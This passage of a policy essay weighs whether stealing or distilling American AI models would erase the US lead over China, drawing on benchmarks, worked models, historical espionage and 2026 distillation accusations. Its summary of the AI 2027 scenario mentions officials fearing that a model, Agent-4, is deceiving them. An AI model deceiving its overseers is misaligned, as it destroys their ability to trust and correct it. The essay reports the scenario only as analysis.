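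Two measurements of the same model can differ widely, as they did for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that on its release the model beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at building web pages on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts were talking of a gap of "weeks".

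A week later, American and British government testers tried the model on 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 never turned a flaw into full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the best American models completed 28.5. Voters can judge whether a web page looks good, but their votes are weak evidence of whether a model can finish a long technical job.

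The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the American models from helping with attacks. A thief with an American model's weights would therefore get all the hacking ability these scores suggest, while paying customers get less.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which also used Arena's ratings, put the best American model 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7% ahead in February 2025. The gap in voters' preferences narrowed, but converting these percentages into months of lead requires knowing how fast the ratings rise.

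The gap may also be wider in paid work than in tests. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. No model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, which the best closed models handled better.

These figures suggest that in late 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly three to four months behind on broad sets of tests, and about twice that on hard tasks that companies cannot easily prepare for. Most of these comparisons cover only open-weight models, so they would overstate the gap if a Chinese company were keeping a better model closed.

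### The lead in unreleased models

Each of these figures also leaves out models that only the labs can use. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. What this does to the lead depends on how long each side waits before it releases a finished model:

lead in existing models = public gap + American delay − Chinese delay

For example, if the public gap is four months, and American labs wait three months to release a finished model while Chinese labs wait one, the real lead is six months.

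American labs probably wait longer than Chinese labs between finishing a model and releasing it. Google must have finished Gemini 4 Argon before September 30, 2026, when it gave the model to selected partners, and it did not release it to the public until October 13. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April, scored 165 on Epoch AI's hacking index, higher than the best open-weight model six months later. A Chinese lab that is behind has less reason to wait, since a model that nearly matches the leaders attracts attention only until the leaders release the next one. But outsiders do not know the real delays on either side, so they cannot say how much larger the true lead is than the gap between public releases.

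### A worked example of stealing a model

Suppose, for illustration, that the best Chinese model is six months behind the best American one, that American models improve at a steady pace, and that labs release each one as soon as it is ready. If China steals the best American model on January 1, the gap falls to zero that day.

How the gap changes after the theft depends on why China was behind. Chinese labs may be imitators that need six months to learn from an American model, for example by distillation, before they can match it. In that case, on April 1 the stolen model is three months out of date but still better than any model made in China, so the gap is three months. On July 1 Chinese labs finish their own model, which is as good as the stolen one. The gap is then six months again, and the stolen model no longer helps China. Over that half year, China was on average three months behind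 instead of six.

Alternatively, Chinese labs may make discoveries as fast as American labs and be behind only because they started later. In that case, if the stolen model brought their research up to the American level, the gap would stay closed because both sides would advance at the same speed.

This result requires the thief to learn how to train the next model as well as keep an equal pace, and the weights reveal little about that training. If Chinese researchers could run the stolen model but learned nothing from it, their own work would still be six months behind, and the gap would reopen as it does for an imitator. If they recovered half of the know-how they were missing, the gap would settle at three months. In general, a lead of L months shrinks permanently to L × (1 − f), where f is the share of the missing know-how that the thief recovers.

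Stealing a model would probably transfer some of the lead, but not all of it. The lab that stole it could train it further, study its structure or use it to write training data and code for a successor. To gain the rest of the lead, the lab would have to reconstruct the data and the many decisions that went into training the model.

China's position probably lies between the two cases. 佘 argues that Moonshot must have made progress of its own, because K3.1 Pro improved even though American companies had tightened their defenses against distillation. One release is weak evidence, but it counts against the view that Chinese labs only copy.

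Repeated thefts would keep China close behind even if it only imitated US models. If it took the newest model every two months, it would never be more than two months behind and would be one month behind on average. Lasting access to a lab's network is therefore worth much more than one stolen model, and a lab that discovers an intruder after the first theft can still protect most of its lead.

If an American lab keeps each model internal for three months before release, and China is six months behind the public model, then China is nine months behind the internal one. Stealing the internal model would close that whole gap, and China would have a better model than any American customer could buy for three months. If Chinese labs only imitate, the stolen copy would stay useful for nine months instead of six, because they would need that long to build an equal model themselves.

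### Secrets as extra chips

Stolen methods help a lab only after it has trained a new model with them. At the rate of improvement RAND gives, about 2.8 times a year, methods that are six months more advanced make the lab's chips about 1.7 times as effective.

Converting that factor back into months also requires knowing how fast the supply of chips grows. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the growth in newly added AI computing capacity at about 2.5 times a year. If labs' training runs grow at that rate, chips and methods together multiply a lab's effective computing power by about seven each year (2.5 × 2.8). A factor of 1.7 is then a little over three months of progress. So if China were six months behind in both chips and methods, stealing every method it lacked would close about half the gap, and the other half would remain until it had more chips.

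Even if the stolen model taught Chinese researchers everything they had been missing, they would still need as much computing power as the Americans to keep pace in building its successors. Without that computing power, the gap would reopen to about three months on this rough estimate.

| What China steals | Gap before | Gap on the day of the theft | Gap a year later if Chinese labs only imitate | Gap a year later if they progress independently |
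|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best public model | 6 months | 0 | 6 months | 0 with full know-how and enough chips; up to 6 without |
| An internal model, finished 3 months before release | 9 months | 0 | 9 months | 0 with full know-how and enough chips; up to 9 without |
| Six months of unpublished methods | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | About 3 months |

The table assumes that an imitator would have learned the stolen methods within six months anyway.

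### What a thief can do with few chips

A shortage of chips also limits how much work China can get from a stolen model. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If both countries used their full shares to run the same model, the United States could do about seven times as much work as China.

A sevenfold shortage matters little to a hacking unit. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. If each chip cost $40,000, that would be 75,000 chips, enough to run about 4,700 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 at 16 chips per copy. Each copy can answer many requests at once.

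The chip shortage also suggests that American secrets may be worth less than the hawks think. With effective computing power growing sevenfold a year, having a seventh of the chips would by itself put a country about a year behind, but China is less than a year behind. Its labs may be concentrating their chips on a few large training runs, learning from American models, or using methods as good as the American ones. The better their methods already are, the fewer are left to steal and the more of the remaining lead consists of chips. National chip totals can't show which explanation is right, because they don't show how many chips each lab used to train its best model.

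### When AI speeds up AI research

The example so far assumes that both countries progress at a steady pace. If a stolen model can do AI research, stealing it also changes how fast the thief progresses.

Suppose that an American lab's internal model lets it make three months' ordinary progress every month, while Chinese labs continue at the ordinary speed. A gap of six months' progress would grow to eighteen in half a year, because the Americans would advance by eighteen and the Chinese by six. If China instead stole the model at the start and had enough chips to use it equally well, the gap would begin at zero and stay there. If China had fewer chips and could move at only twice the ordinary speed, the Americans would pull ahead by six months' progress over the half year. The theft would still have saved China twelve months' progress, compared with at most six in the earlier example.

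Rapid progress also makes a stolen model go out of date sooner. If the American lab were working at ten times the ordinary speed, after two weeks the stolen model would be behind by about five months of ordinary progress. Whether the thief keeps up depends on whether it can start the same process of self-improvement and on how many chips it has for experiments.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes such a theft. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its own models to speed up its research. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its best company is about six months behind. The Chinese government gathers the country's chips and researchers in one protected zone to catch up. Its spies believe they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, so they wait for a better model despite the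 risk that OpenBrain will improve its security. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which has tripled the speed of OpenBrain's work on better methods. OpenBrain's security can then keep out organized criminals but not the most capable states.

The theft brings China level only briefly. Within about a month OpenBrain has a better model, Agent-3, and by September its successor, Agent-4, is making roughly a year's progress in methods every week. In October the Chinese project is about two months behind, so American officials see little room to pause Agent-4, even though they fear it is deceiving them. That lead is shorter than the six months at the start, but at Agent-4's pace it amounts to several years of ordinary research.

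These numbers are Kokotajlo and colleagues' judgments, and the outcome depends on them. The multipliers apply only to better methods, since AI researchers cannot speed up the supply of chips. With less computing power, China would have fallen further behind after the theft. If OpenBrain had needed a year to produce Agent-3, China could have caught up and stayed level for most of that year. The scenario supports the hawks' claim that one theft could remove much of the time available for caution, but not the stronger claim that a thief would keep pace with the lab it stole from.

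*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson from the research organization Forethought, gives a more general model. It defines r as the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. If r is above one, each improvement adds enough AI research effort to make the next doubling arrive sooner, so progress accelerates even without new chips. Progress slows again if r is below one, because improvements become harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. Eth and Davidson judge from past progress in software that r could well be above one. They also conclude that the months needed to train models and the computing power needed for experiments would probably not be enough to prevent the acceleration.

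Their paper helps to show when a theft would matter most, though it is not about espionage. If China follows the same accelerating path as the United States but two months behind, the difference in ability keeps growing even though the gap in time stays at two months. A theft early in the acceleration could put China on that path months sooner than it would have got there alone. If r is below one, the leader soon slows down, and China could catch up on its own a little later. A shortage of chips for experiments would hurt China in either case, even if it did not stop the acceleration.

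### Whether the best model decides which country wins

These calculations rest on the assumption that the quality of the best model is what matters. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes this in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that technologies such as electricity and computers change the balance of power by spreading through a whole economy over decades. On his account, the country that gains most is the one that trains many ordinary engineers to use the technology, even if other countries made the key inventions.

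Ding's cases include the decades before the First World War, when Germany led the world in chemicals but the United States overtook its rivals economically. He credits the spread of American machine tools, and of mechanical engineers who could work with them, across many industries. Later in the twentieth century, Japan became a leader in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake their country. It did not, which Ding attributes to the larger American supply of software engineers and the wider use of computers in American businesses. In a 2023 article he argued that China is much weaker at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. Stealing a model would not make China better at spreading them.

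In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and changing how people work. Factories needed decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that governments could keep powerful AI from spreading and would rather make society resilient to its misuse.

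If Chinese labs only imitate, a stolen model is out of date in about six months, which is hardly enough time for a hospital system to choose software, test it and train its staff. In most of the economy, a Chinese company would do better with a slightly weaker model that it can improve and support for years. The best open-weight models already meet that need.

The hawks reply that AI can spread faster than electric motors because customers get it over the internet, and that some of the most important uses need hardly any customers. Anthropic's estimate that a government could field a new military ability within weeks assumes both. A hacking unit can work with a few copies, and an AI lab can automate its own research without any other organization adopting the system. In these uses, a gap of a few months can also determine whether a system succeeds, as it did in the July tests, when Kimi K3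 failed to take full control through any of the 41 browser flaws.

That reply is convincing for espionage, some weapons and AI research, but much less so for the claim that theft would end the United States' economic lead. It also becomes less convincing as open models improve. Bogaart and colleagues report that, in a controlled test, the open Chinese model GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Chinese hackers can already download that model, so stealing a better American one would give them an advantage only until a Chinese lab released something equally good.

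## What past espionage did to national technology leads

The best evidence on whether theft erases a lead comes from older technologies, because historians and economists have had decades to work out what spies took and what their governments did with it. Aschenbrenner uses the atomic bomb as his comparison.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium bomb, in August 1949, four years after the first American test. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), with a Stanford historian of the Soviet project, describes what the spies supplied. In October 1941 Moscow received a secret British report from the spy John Cairncross. It concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos from 1944, later sent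 a rather detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He also explained how plutonium behaves, because Soviet scientists had none to study.

Moscow had physicists who could use this material. By 1941 two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated that about 10 kilograms of uranium would be enough for a bomb, close to the British figure. They had started from an article in a Cambridge journal.

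Even so, the British report changed nothing for almost a year. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, thought the information was so good that it might be a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942. He made the bomb his top priority only after Hiroshima, when newspapers had already reported that such a bomb worked.

Fuchs could not supply uranium, reactors or factories. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find enough uranium. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the atomic project, about half of them in prospecting and mining. Engineers had to shut down the first plutonium reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had promised a bomb by 1947. He estimated that the 100 tons of uranium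 oxide a Soviet team found hidden in a German town saved a year on the first experimental reactor.

History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate that Fuchs brought the Soviet bomb forward by six months to two years. If that estimate is right, the American lead would have been four and a half to six years without Fuchs, and he cut it by between a tenth and a third. Holloway gives no figure, but thinks Soviet scientists could have gone ahead without the intelligence, though more slowly. When former Soviet intelligence officers claimed the credit in the 1990s, the scientists published the secret record. They agreed that the spies had helped them avoid wrong approaches, but pointed to many questions they had to answer themselves.

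The hydrogen bomb offers a rough comparison of work with and without stolen information. In 1948 Fuchs passed on a 1946 American concept, and the Soviet leadership set up two groups to study such a bomb. Zeldovich's group saw the material. The other group, which included Andrei Sakharov, did not, yet Sakharov devised the design that the Soviet Union tested first, in 1953. His talent may explain that result. The result also fits the expectation that a rival's unfinished idea is worth much less than the plans for a tested bomb.

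### The graphite secret

Aschenbrenner's model for the AI labs is the earlier race with Germany for the atomic bomb, which he thinks secrecy decided. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing work on nuclear fission, in case German scientists used it. Niels Bohr objected that secrecy had no place in physics, and Enrico Fermi lost his temper. Situational Awareness recounts that Fermi eventually gave in and withheld measurements suggesting that graphite could serve as a *moderator*, the material that slows neutrons to sustain a reactor's chain reaction. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite would absorb too many neutrons, and he had no American measurements to check his result against. Germany pursued heavy water instead, a choice that Aschenbrenner says "ultimately doomed" its bomb effort.

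German wartime reports contradict much of this account. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, translated several of them and recalculated the measurements with modern data. A moderator must absorb few neutrons, and physicists express a material's tendency to absorb them as an area, here in millibarns (mb). Fermi's 1940 result for pure carbon was 3.0 mb. Werner Heisenberg had already predicted the same value in a report for the German army, and another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could work with anything up to 7.8 mb.

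Bothe tested the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity and got 9.2 mb. Park and colleagues correct this to about 7.7 mb, which leaves almost no margin. Bothe was still right that the graphite was impractical, because it contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. He did not detect the boron, but Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist in Göttingen, found it three months later. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it acknowledged the impurities but still rejected graphite, on the grounds that nobody could make it purer.

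American physicists had the same trouble with boron until they learned of an unusually pure petroleum coke from a Pennsylvania oil company. Officials then gave the graphite order the highest priority in the war economy, and Fermi's reactor ran in December 1942. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for making steel.

Fermi's measurements might therefore have alerted the Germans sooner to a problem they found anyway and could not fix. Graphite was also not the only obstacle. Klaus Gottstein argues that Germany ended its bomb work because a bomb would have been expensive, slow to build and useless for winning the war. Szilard's caution was reasonable, since he could not have known any of this in 1940, but the episode is poor evidence that one withheld result can decide a race. Withholding research could also draw attention to it. A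 review of Holloway's book, *Stalin and the Bomb*, mentions that the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed when nuclear articles suddenly vanished from American publications.

### Twenty years of East German spying

East Germany stole from industries across the West German economy, and a record of what it took survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used this record to estimate what the theft was worth. The record covers everything that informants in the West sent to the Stasi, the East German security ministry, from 1970 to 1989. An earlier version of the study (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) describes 189,725 items, each with a date, the informant's code name and a list of keywords.

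They used the keywords to match each item to an industry, and then tested whether industries that received more stolen information caught up faster with their West German counterparts. Their measure was *total factor productivity* (TFP), the output an industry gets from a given amount of labor and capital. In simplified form, they estimated:

change in log(West German TFP ÷ East German TFP) = β × stolen information received earlier + other factors

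The other factors included each side's own research and the initial gap. A negative β means that industries with more stolen information closed more of the gap.

To check whether spies had simply concentrated on industries that were already improving, Glitz and Meyersson looked separately at information from informants already in place at the start of the period, and at what happened when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects. As a further check, they confirmed that the stolen information had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed economies.

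A study of East German industrial espionage estimated that without it, the country's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, an industry at 40% of the West German level would otherwise have been at about 35%. The benefit was larger in electronics, where the productivity gap was 416% in 1989 and would have been 562% without espionage, according to the study's 2017 version. Two decades of successful theft thus slowed East Germany's decline in some industries but still left the country far behind.

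Most of East Germany's gains from espionage came from a few high-quality items, and industries already close to their West German counterparts gained the most. Both findings support the case for securing AI labs, because Chinese labs are close behind American ones and a single good idea can be very valuable. However, theft tended to displace East Germany's own research, and the historian Kristie Macrakis had argued that the secrecy of the Stasi's program clashed with the openness that science needs. East Germany also had little access to Western technology through trade, foreign investment or migration, so theft probably mattered more to it than it would to a country with other ways to learn.

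A theft can also hurt the victim without helping the thief much. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2025) collected 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage against American firms, and China was the beneficiary in 80% of them. Successful theft reduced a firm's revenue and research spending by about 40% within five years, while failed attempts had no such effect. American exports in the affected industries fell by 60% over ten years, but Chinese exports showed no net gain.

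These effects are very large, but the cases that become public may be unusually damaging. They still suggest that a lead can also be lost when the leading company earns less and cuts its research. An AI lab that lost customers to a cheap copy of its model would likewise have less money to develop the next one.

### Why stolen plans did not produce an equal fighter

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that modern weapons have become so complex that copying them saves a rival little time or money. They compare Germany's success in catching up before the First World War with China's struggle to do so a century later.

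In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all existing ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, yet it matched the new type within three to five years. Its steel and chemical companies already had most of the skills it needed. When the two fleets fought at Jutland in 1916, they fired with almost equal accuracy.

China had much more help in copying the F-22, the stealth fighter the United States put into service in 2005. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for stealth fighters, and China obtained an older American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. China also spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. Its stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about twenty years after work began. Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22,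 with weaker engines and a shape that was easier for radar to detect from the sides and rear.

A country that steals a design may lack the *absorptive capacity* to use it, meaning the laboratories, machines and trained people needed to turn a plan into a product. A spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how to make quiet American submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The country may also lack tacit knowledge. A modern combat aircraft has about 300,000 components, and its engineers learn through years of testing which small details matter. For example, three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35, so a defector could reveal only a fraction of what they knew.

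Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. When the United States tried to reproduce a material it had once made for its nuclear warheads, few records remained and almost all the experts had left. It took ten years and more than $90 million to succeed.

Two cases cannot establish a general rule, and Gilli and Gilli do not claim that China is bound to fail. China got a stealth fighter twelve years after the United States did. *Back to Bipolarity* (Lind 2024) argues that China's rise has transformed the balance of power. But the argument for preserving the US lead requires only delay, and twelve years would be an enormous lead in AI.

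### How AI models and research secrets differ

Fuchs gave Moscow a description of a bomb, and the hackers gave Beijing plans for an aircraft. A weights file, however, is the finished product, and a thief can copy it without the precision manufacturing that held back the J-20. Situational Awareness compares stealing one to the Nazis getting "an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb" made at Los Alamos.

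The theft of silkworms may be a better comparison to the theft of an AI model. Glitz and Meyersson recount how two monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China in the sixth century, which broke the Chinese monopoly on silk production and gave the Byzantine Empire a major industry. The Byzantines could breed more silkworms from the eggs without understanding how a silkworm makes silk, much as a thief can run many copies of a model without knowing how to train one. But one theft was enough for the Byzantines because silkworms, unlike AI models, did not go out of date within months.

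Some uses of a stolen model would still face the obstacles that Gilli and Gilli describe. They expected armed forces to need heavy investment and much trial and error to build AI into weapons. Using the model for hacking would require much less of that work.

Algorithmic secrets are more like the information Fuchs and the Stasi's informants supplied, because the thief has to build something with them. Some are easy to explain. Others, such as how to keep a training run going for months on thousands of chips or which early signs of trouble to take seriously, are closer to an aircraft engineer's skills. Gilli and Gilli quote former defense secretary Ashton Carter and his coauthors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Chinese labs already have much of this experience. They are most likely to lack what American labs have learned from training runs too large for the chips Chinese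 labs have.

A few people can also carry away more of an AI lab's knowledge than they could of a fighter program's. Aschenbrenner estimates that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key details of a given breakthrough. He finds this encouraging, because a lab can vet and monitor that many. But it means a rival might learn most of those details by hiring a handful of these people. And if a lab develops a model that can run experiments and rescue failing training runs, some of the lab's tacit knowledge will be in the weights, where a thief can copy it.

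The value of the time saved also differs between nuclear weapons and AI. History Today considers six months to two years insignificant in a nuclear standoff that lasted decades. If a theft of AI secrets saved the same share of a six-month lead as Fuchs saved of the American nuclear lead, a tenth to a third, it would save three weeks to two months. How much that matters depends on how fast AI is improving at the time.

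The Soviet bomb project needed uranium in roughly the way a thief of AI models needs chips, and American control of the supply did not last. In December 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. The following year the Soviet Union found large deposits in its zone of Germany, as Holloway recounts. Advanced chips are harder to obtain than ore because a country has to learn to make them. China's trouble with jet engines suggests that money and stolen plans shorten that process only a little.

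## What has been taken from American AI companies so far

No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. Thieves have taken internal conversations, chip plans and training data from American AI companies and their suppliers. If the accusations made in 2026 are right, Chinese companies have also gained a great deal by training their own models on the answers of American ones, without breaking in.

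### Insiders and intruders

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read a forum where employees discussed their work. Toner told the senators that the intruder took proprietary information about how the company develops its AI, so this was a theft of algorithmic secrets. OpenAI told its staff that April but kept the breach from the public until *The New York Times* reported it in July 2024. According to the newspaper, the company's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

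Nobody has shown that the forum's contents reached China, but the breach supports Aschenbrenner's claim that the labs guarded their secrets poorly, because a lone outsider could access them.

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, has a much clearer connection to China. Ding copied large volumes of confidential files in 2022 and 2023. Toner says much of the material concerned Google's TPU chips. Other files described the machines and software that join thousands of chips into one system for training models. Prosecutors said he uploaded the files to a personal account over about a year, while taking a senior post at one Chinese technology company and founding another. Google investigated in late 2023, after noticing further uploads and learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as head of his own company.

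In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to Toner, this was the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an organization connected to it, but not that the government asked for it. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a talent program in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. The application is good evidence of what Ding wanted, but it doesn't show that Chinese intelligence recruited or directed him.

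Without leading-edge factories, China probably gained little from the chip plans. The files on linking chips together may be more useful, because Chinese companies also need to link the chips they already have.

In early April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a major supplier of training data to leading American AI companies. Toner thinks much of this data could help train advanced models, though she did not connect the hackers to China. Any buyer could use such data, however, and even a lab that guards its own network perfectly can lose data it has commissioned from a supplier.

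OpenAI had two further security failures in 2026. In May, attackers compromised it through its supply chain, meaning software or services it gets from others. In July, the startup Hacktron broke into the company. This is worrying because a state's intelligence service has far more people and tools than a startup, although getting into part of a company's network is still far short of copying terabytes of weights out of it.

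Outsiders also reportedly gained access to Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model. Someone who uses a model without permission can do so only until the company notices and cuts them off, unlike someone who has stolen the weights.

In April 2026, Toner gave the senators a list of known thefts that included algorithms, hardware and data but no finished model. American officials' most serious accusations against Chinese AI companies came later that year and concerned distillation.

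### What a rival can learn from a model's answers

Google researchers developed the original form of distillation in 2015 for models that recognized images and speech. A small "student" model learned from the probabilities that a large "teacher" gave to every possible answer. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 95% and Sydney 4%. The student learns the right answer and also learns which wrong answer is tempting. Training adjusts the student to make this quantity as small as possible:

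−Σ p(y) log q(y)

Here p(y) is the teacher's probability for answer y, q(y) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The quantity is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

A company that buys access to a rival's chatbot usually gets only text, such as the word "Canberra". It can then train its student model to minimize −log q(y) for the answer it received. Averaged over many answers from the teacher, this approximates the full sum. The company can therefore make up for seeing only text by asking a great many questions.

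Toner describes distillation of today's chatbots as mainly a way of making training data. The distiller writes questions in an area where its own model is weak, such as programming, and has a stronger model answer them. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts or invent practice problems. This replaces work that skilled people would otherwise have to do.

Even millions of answers do not amount to a copy of the model. The student learns to imitate the teacher on the kinds of questions its developers asked, and may do badly on others. Its developers still need a capable model to start from, because a weak one cannot reproduce difficult reasoning however many examples it is trained on. They also do not learn how the teacher was designed or trained, so they cannot use the answers to build its successor.

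The most valuable part of an answer for this purpose is often the *reasoning trace*, the working a model writes out before it replies. A student model trained on the working for a hard mathematics problem can imitate each step instead of having to find its own route to the solution. American labs therefore try to hide their models' full reasoning from customers.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

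OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported in February 2026 that others had distilled their models. According to Lawfare, Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detailed account. It accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It said the companies used resellers to get around this, and that one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

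Anthropic identified the companies by comparing network addresses and other technical details of the requests, and in some cases other firms had seen the same customers on their own services. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own model to avoid subjects that China censors.

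The evidence against MiniMax is the most telling, because Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. An ordinary customer might do the same, but Anthropic says the campaign's timing also matched MiniMax's published product plans.

None of this directly involves the Chinese state. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to companies, and its evidence concerned their accounts and employees.

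Anthropic later reported much larger figures. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a letter dated June 10, seen by Reuters, in which Anthropic told two US senators that operators tied to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models, had carried out the largest known campaign against it. In September, Anthropic published a report on misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to a news story on that report from the radio station WDEZ, Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

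| Company accused | Period, or date of Anthropic's report | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic said the company wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Report of February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | Report of February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Report of February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |
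| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Abilities for its Qwen models |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Abilities for its Qwen models |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals cannot simply be added. The rise since February may mean that Chinese companies were distilling more, or that Anthropic had got better at spotting them.

The September report also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of sending their customers' live conversations to Claude and training on the replies. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* adds that Moonshot allegedly showed customers Claude's answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. If so, people who judged Kimi by Moonshot's chat service may sometimes have been judging Claude, and so overestimated how close China was to the United States. Tests that run Kimi's published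 weights directly avoid this problem.

### The US government's accusations and the Chinese replies

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made the labs' complaint official in a memo saying that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he warned that these campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The memo came out a few weeks before Trump was due in Beijing to seek economic concessions.

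Kratsios conceded that the resulting models do not have the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The *Examiner* also wrote of foreign actors "cracking into" American networks, but the memo's complaint was about distillation. A company that distills a model under a false name breaks the terms of service, but it does so through an account on a publicly available service.

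The next accusation came a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, when Kratsios said that the company had used large-scale, covert distillation to take abilities from Claude Fable 5, which Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, describes as Anthropic's most powerful model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the day before that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Such traces are hard to interpret without knowing what they are. People post AI-written text all over the internet, so a model trained on web pages can pick up another model's phrasing even if its developer never queried that model.

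Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked in reply to Kratsios that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and said that officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's answers.

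Xian's dates leave out that people were using Fable 5 before July 1, since eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* mentions that it came under restrictions on June 12. Moonshot could therefore have collected answers from it at least a month before launching K3. It would not have needed to train the whole model in that time, because labs commonly add examples of this kind in the last stages of training. Xian's reply shows that Fable 5 cannot account for most of the work that went into K3, but Moonshot might still have used it to improve the model near the end.

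Some independent evidence came in August from *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, in which Panfilov and colleagues described a security flaw that could expose the hidden reasoning of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* reports that the companies had known about the flaw since May and had not fixed it. Panfilov and colleagues also found "suggestive but inconclusive" evidence that the Chinese makers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 had trained on such reasoning, which those companies may have obtained through the flaw.

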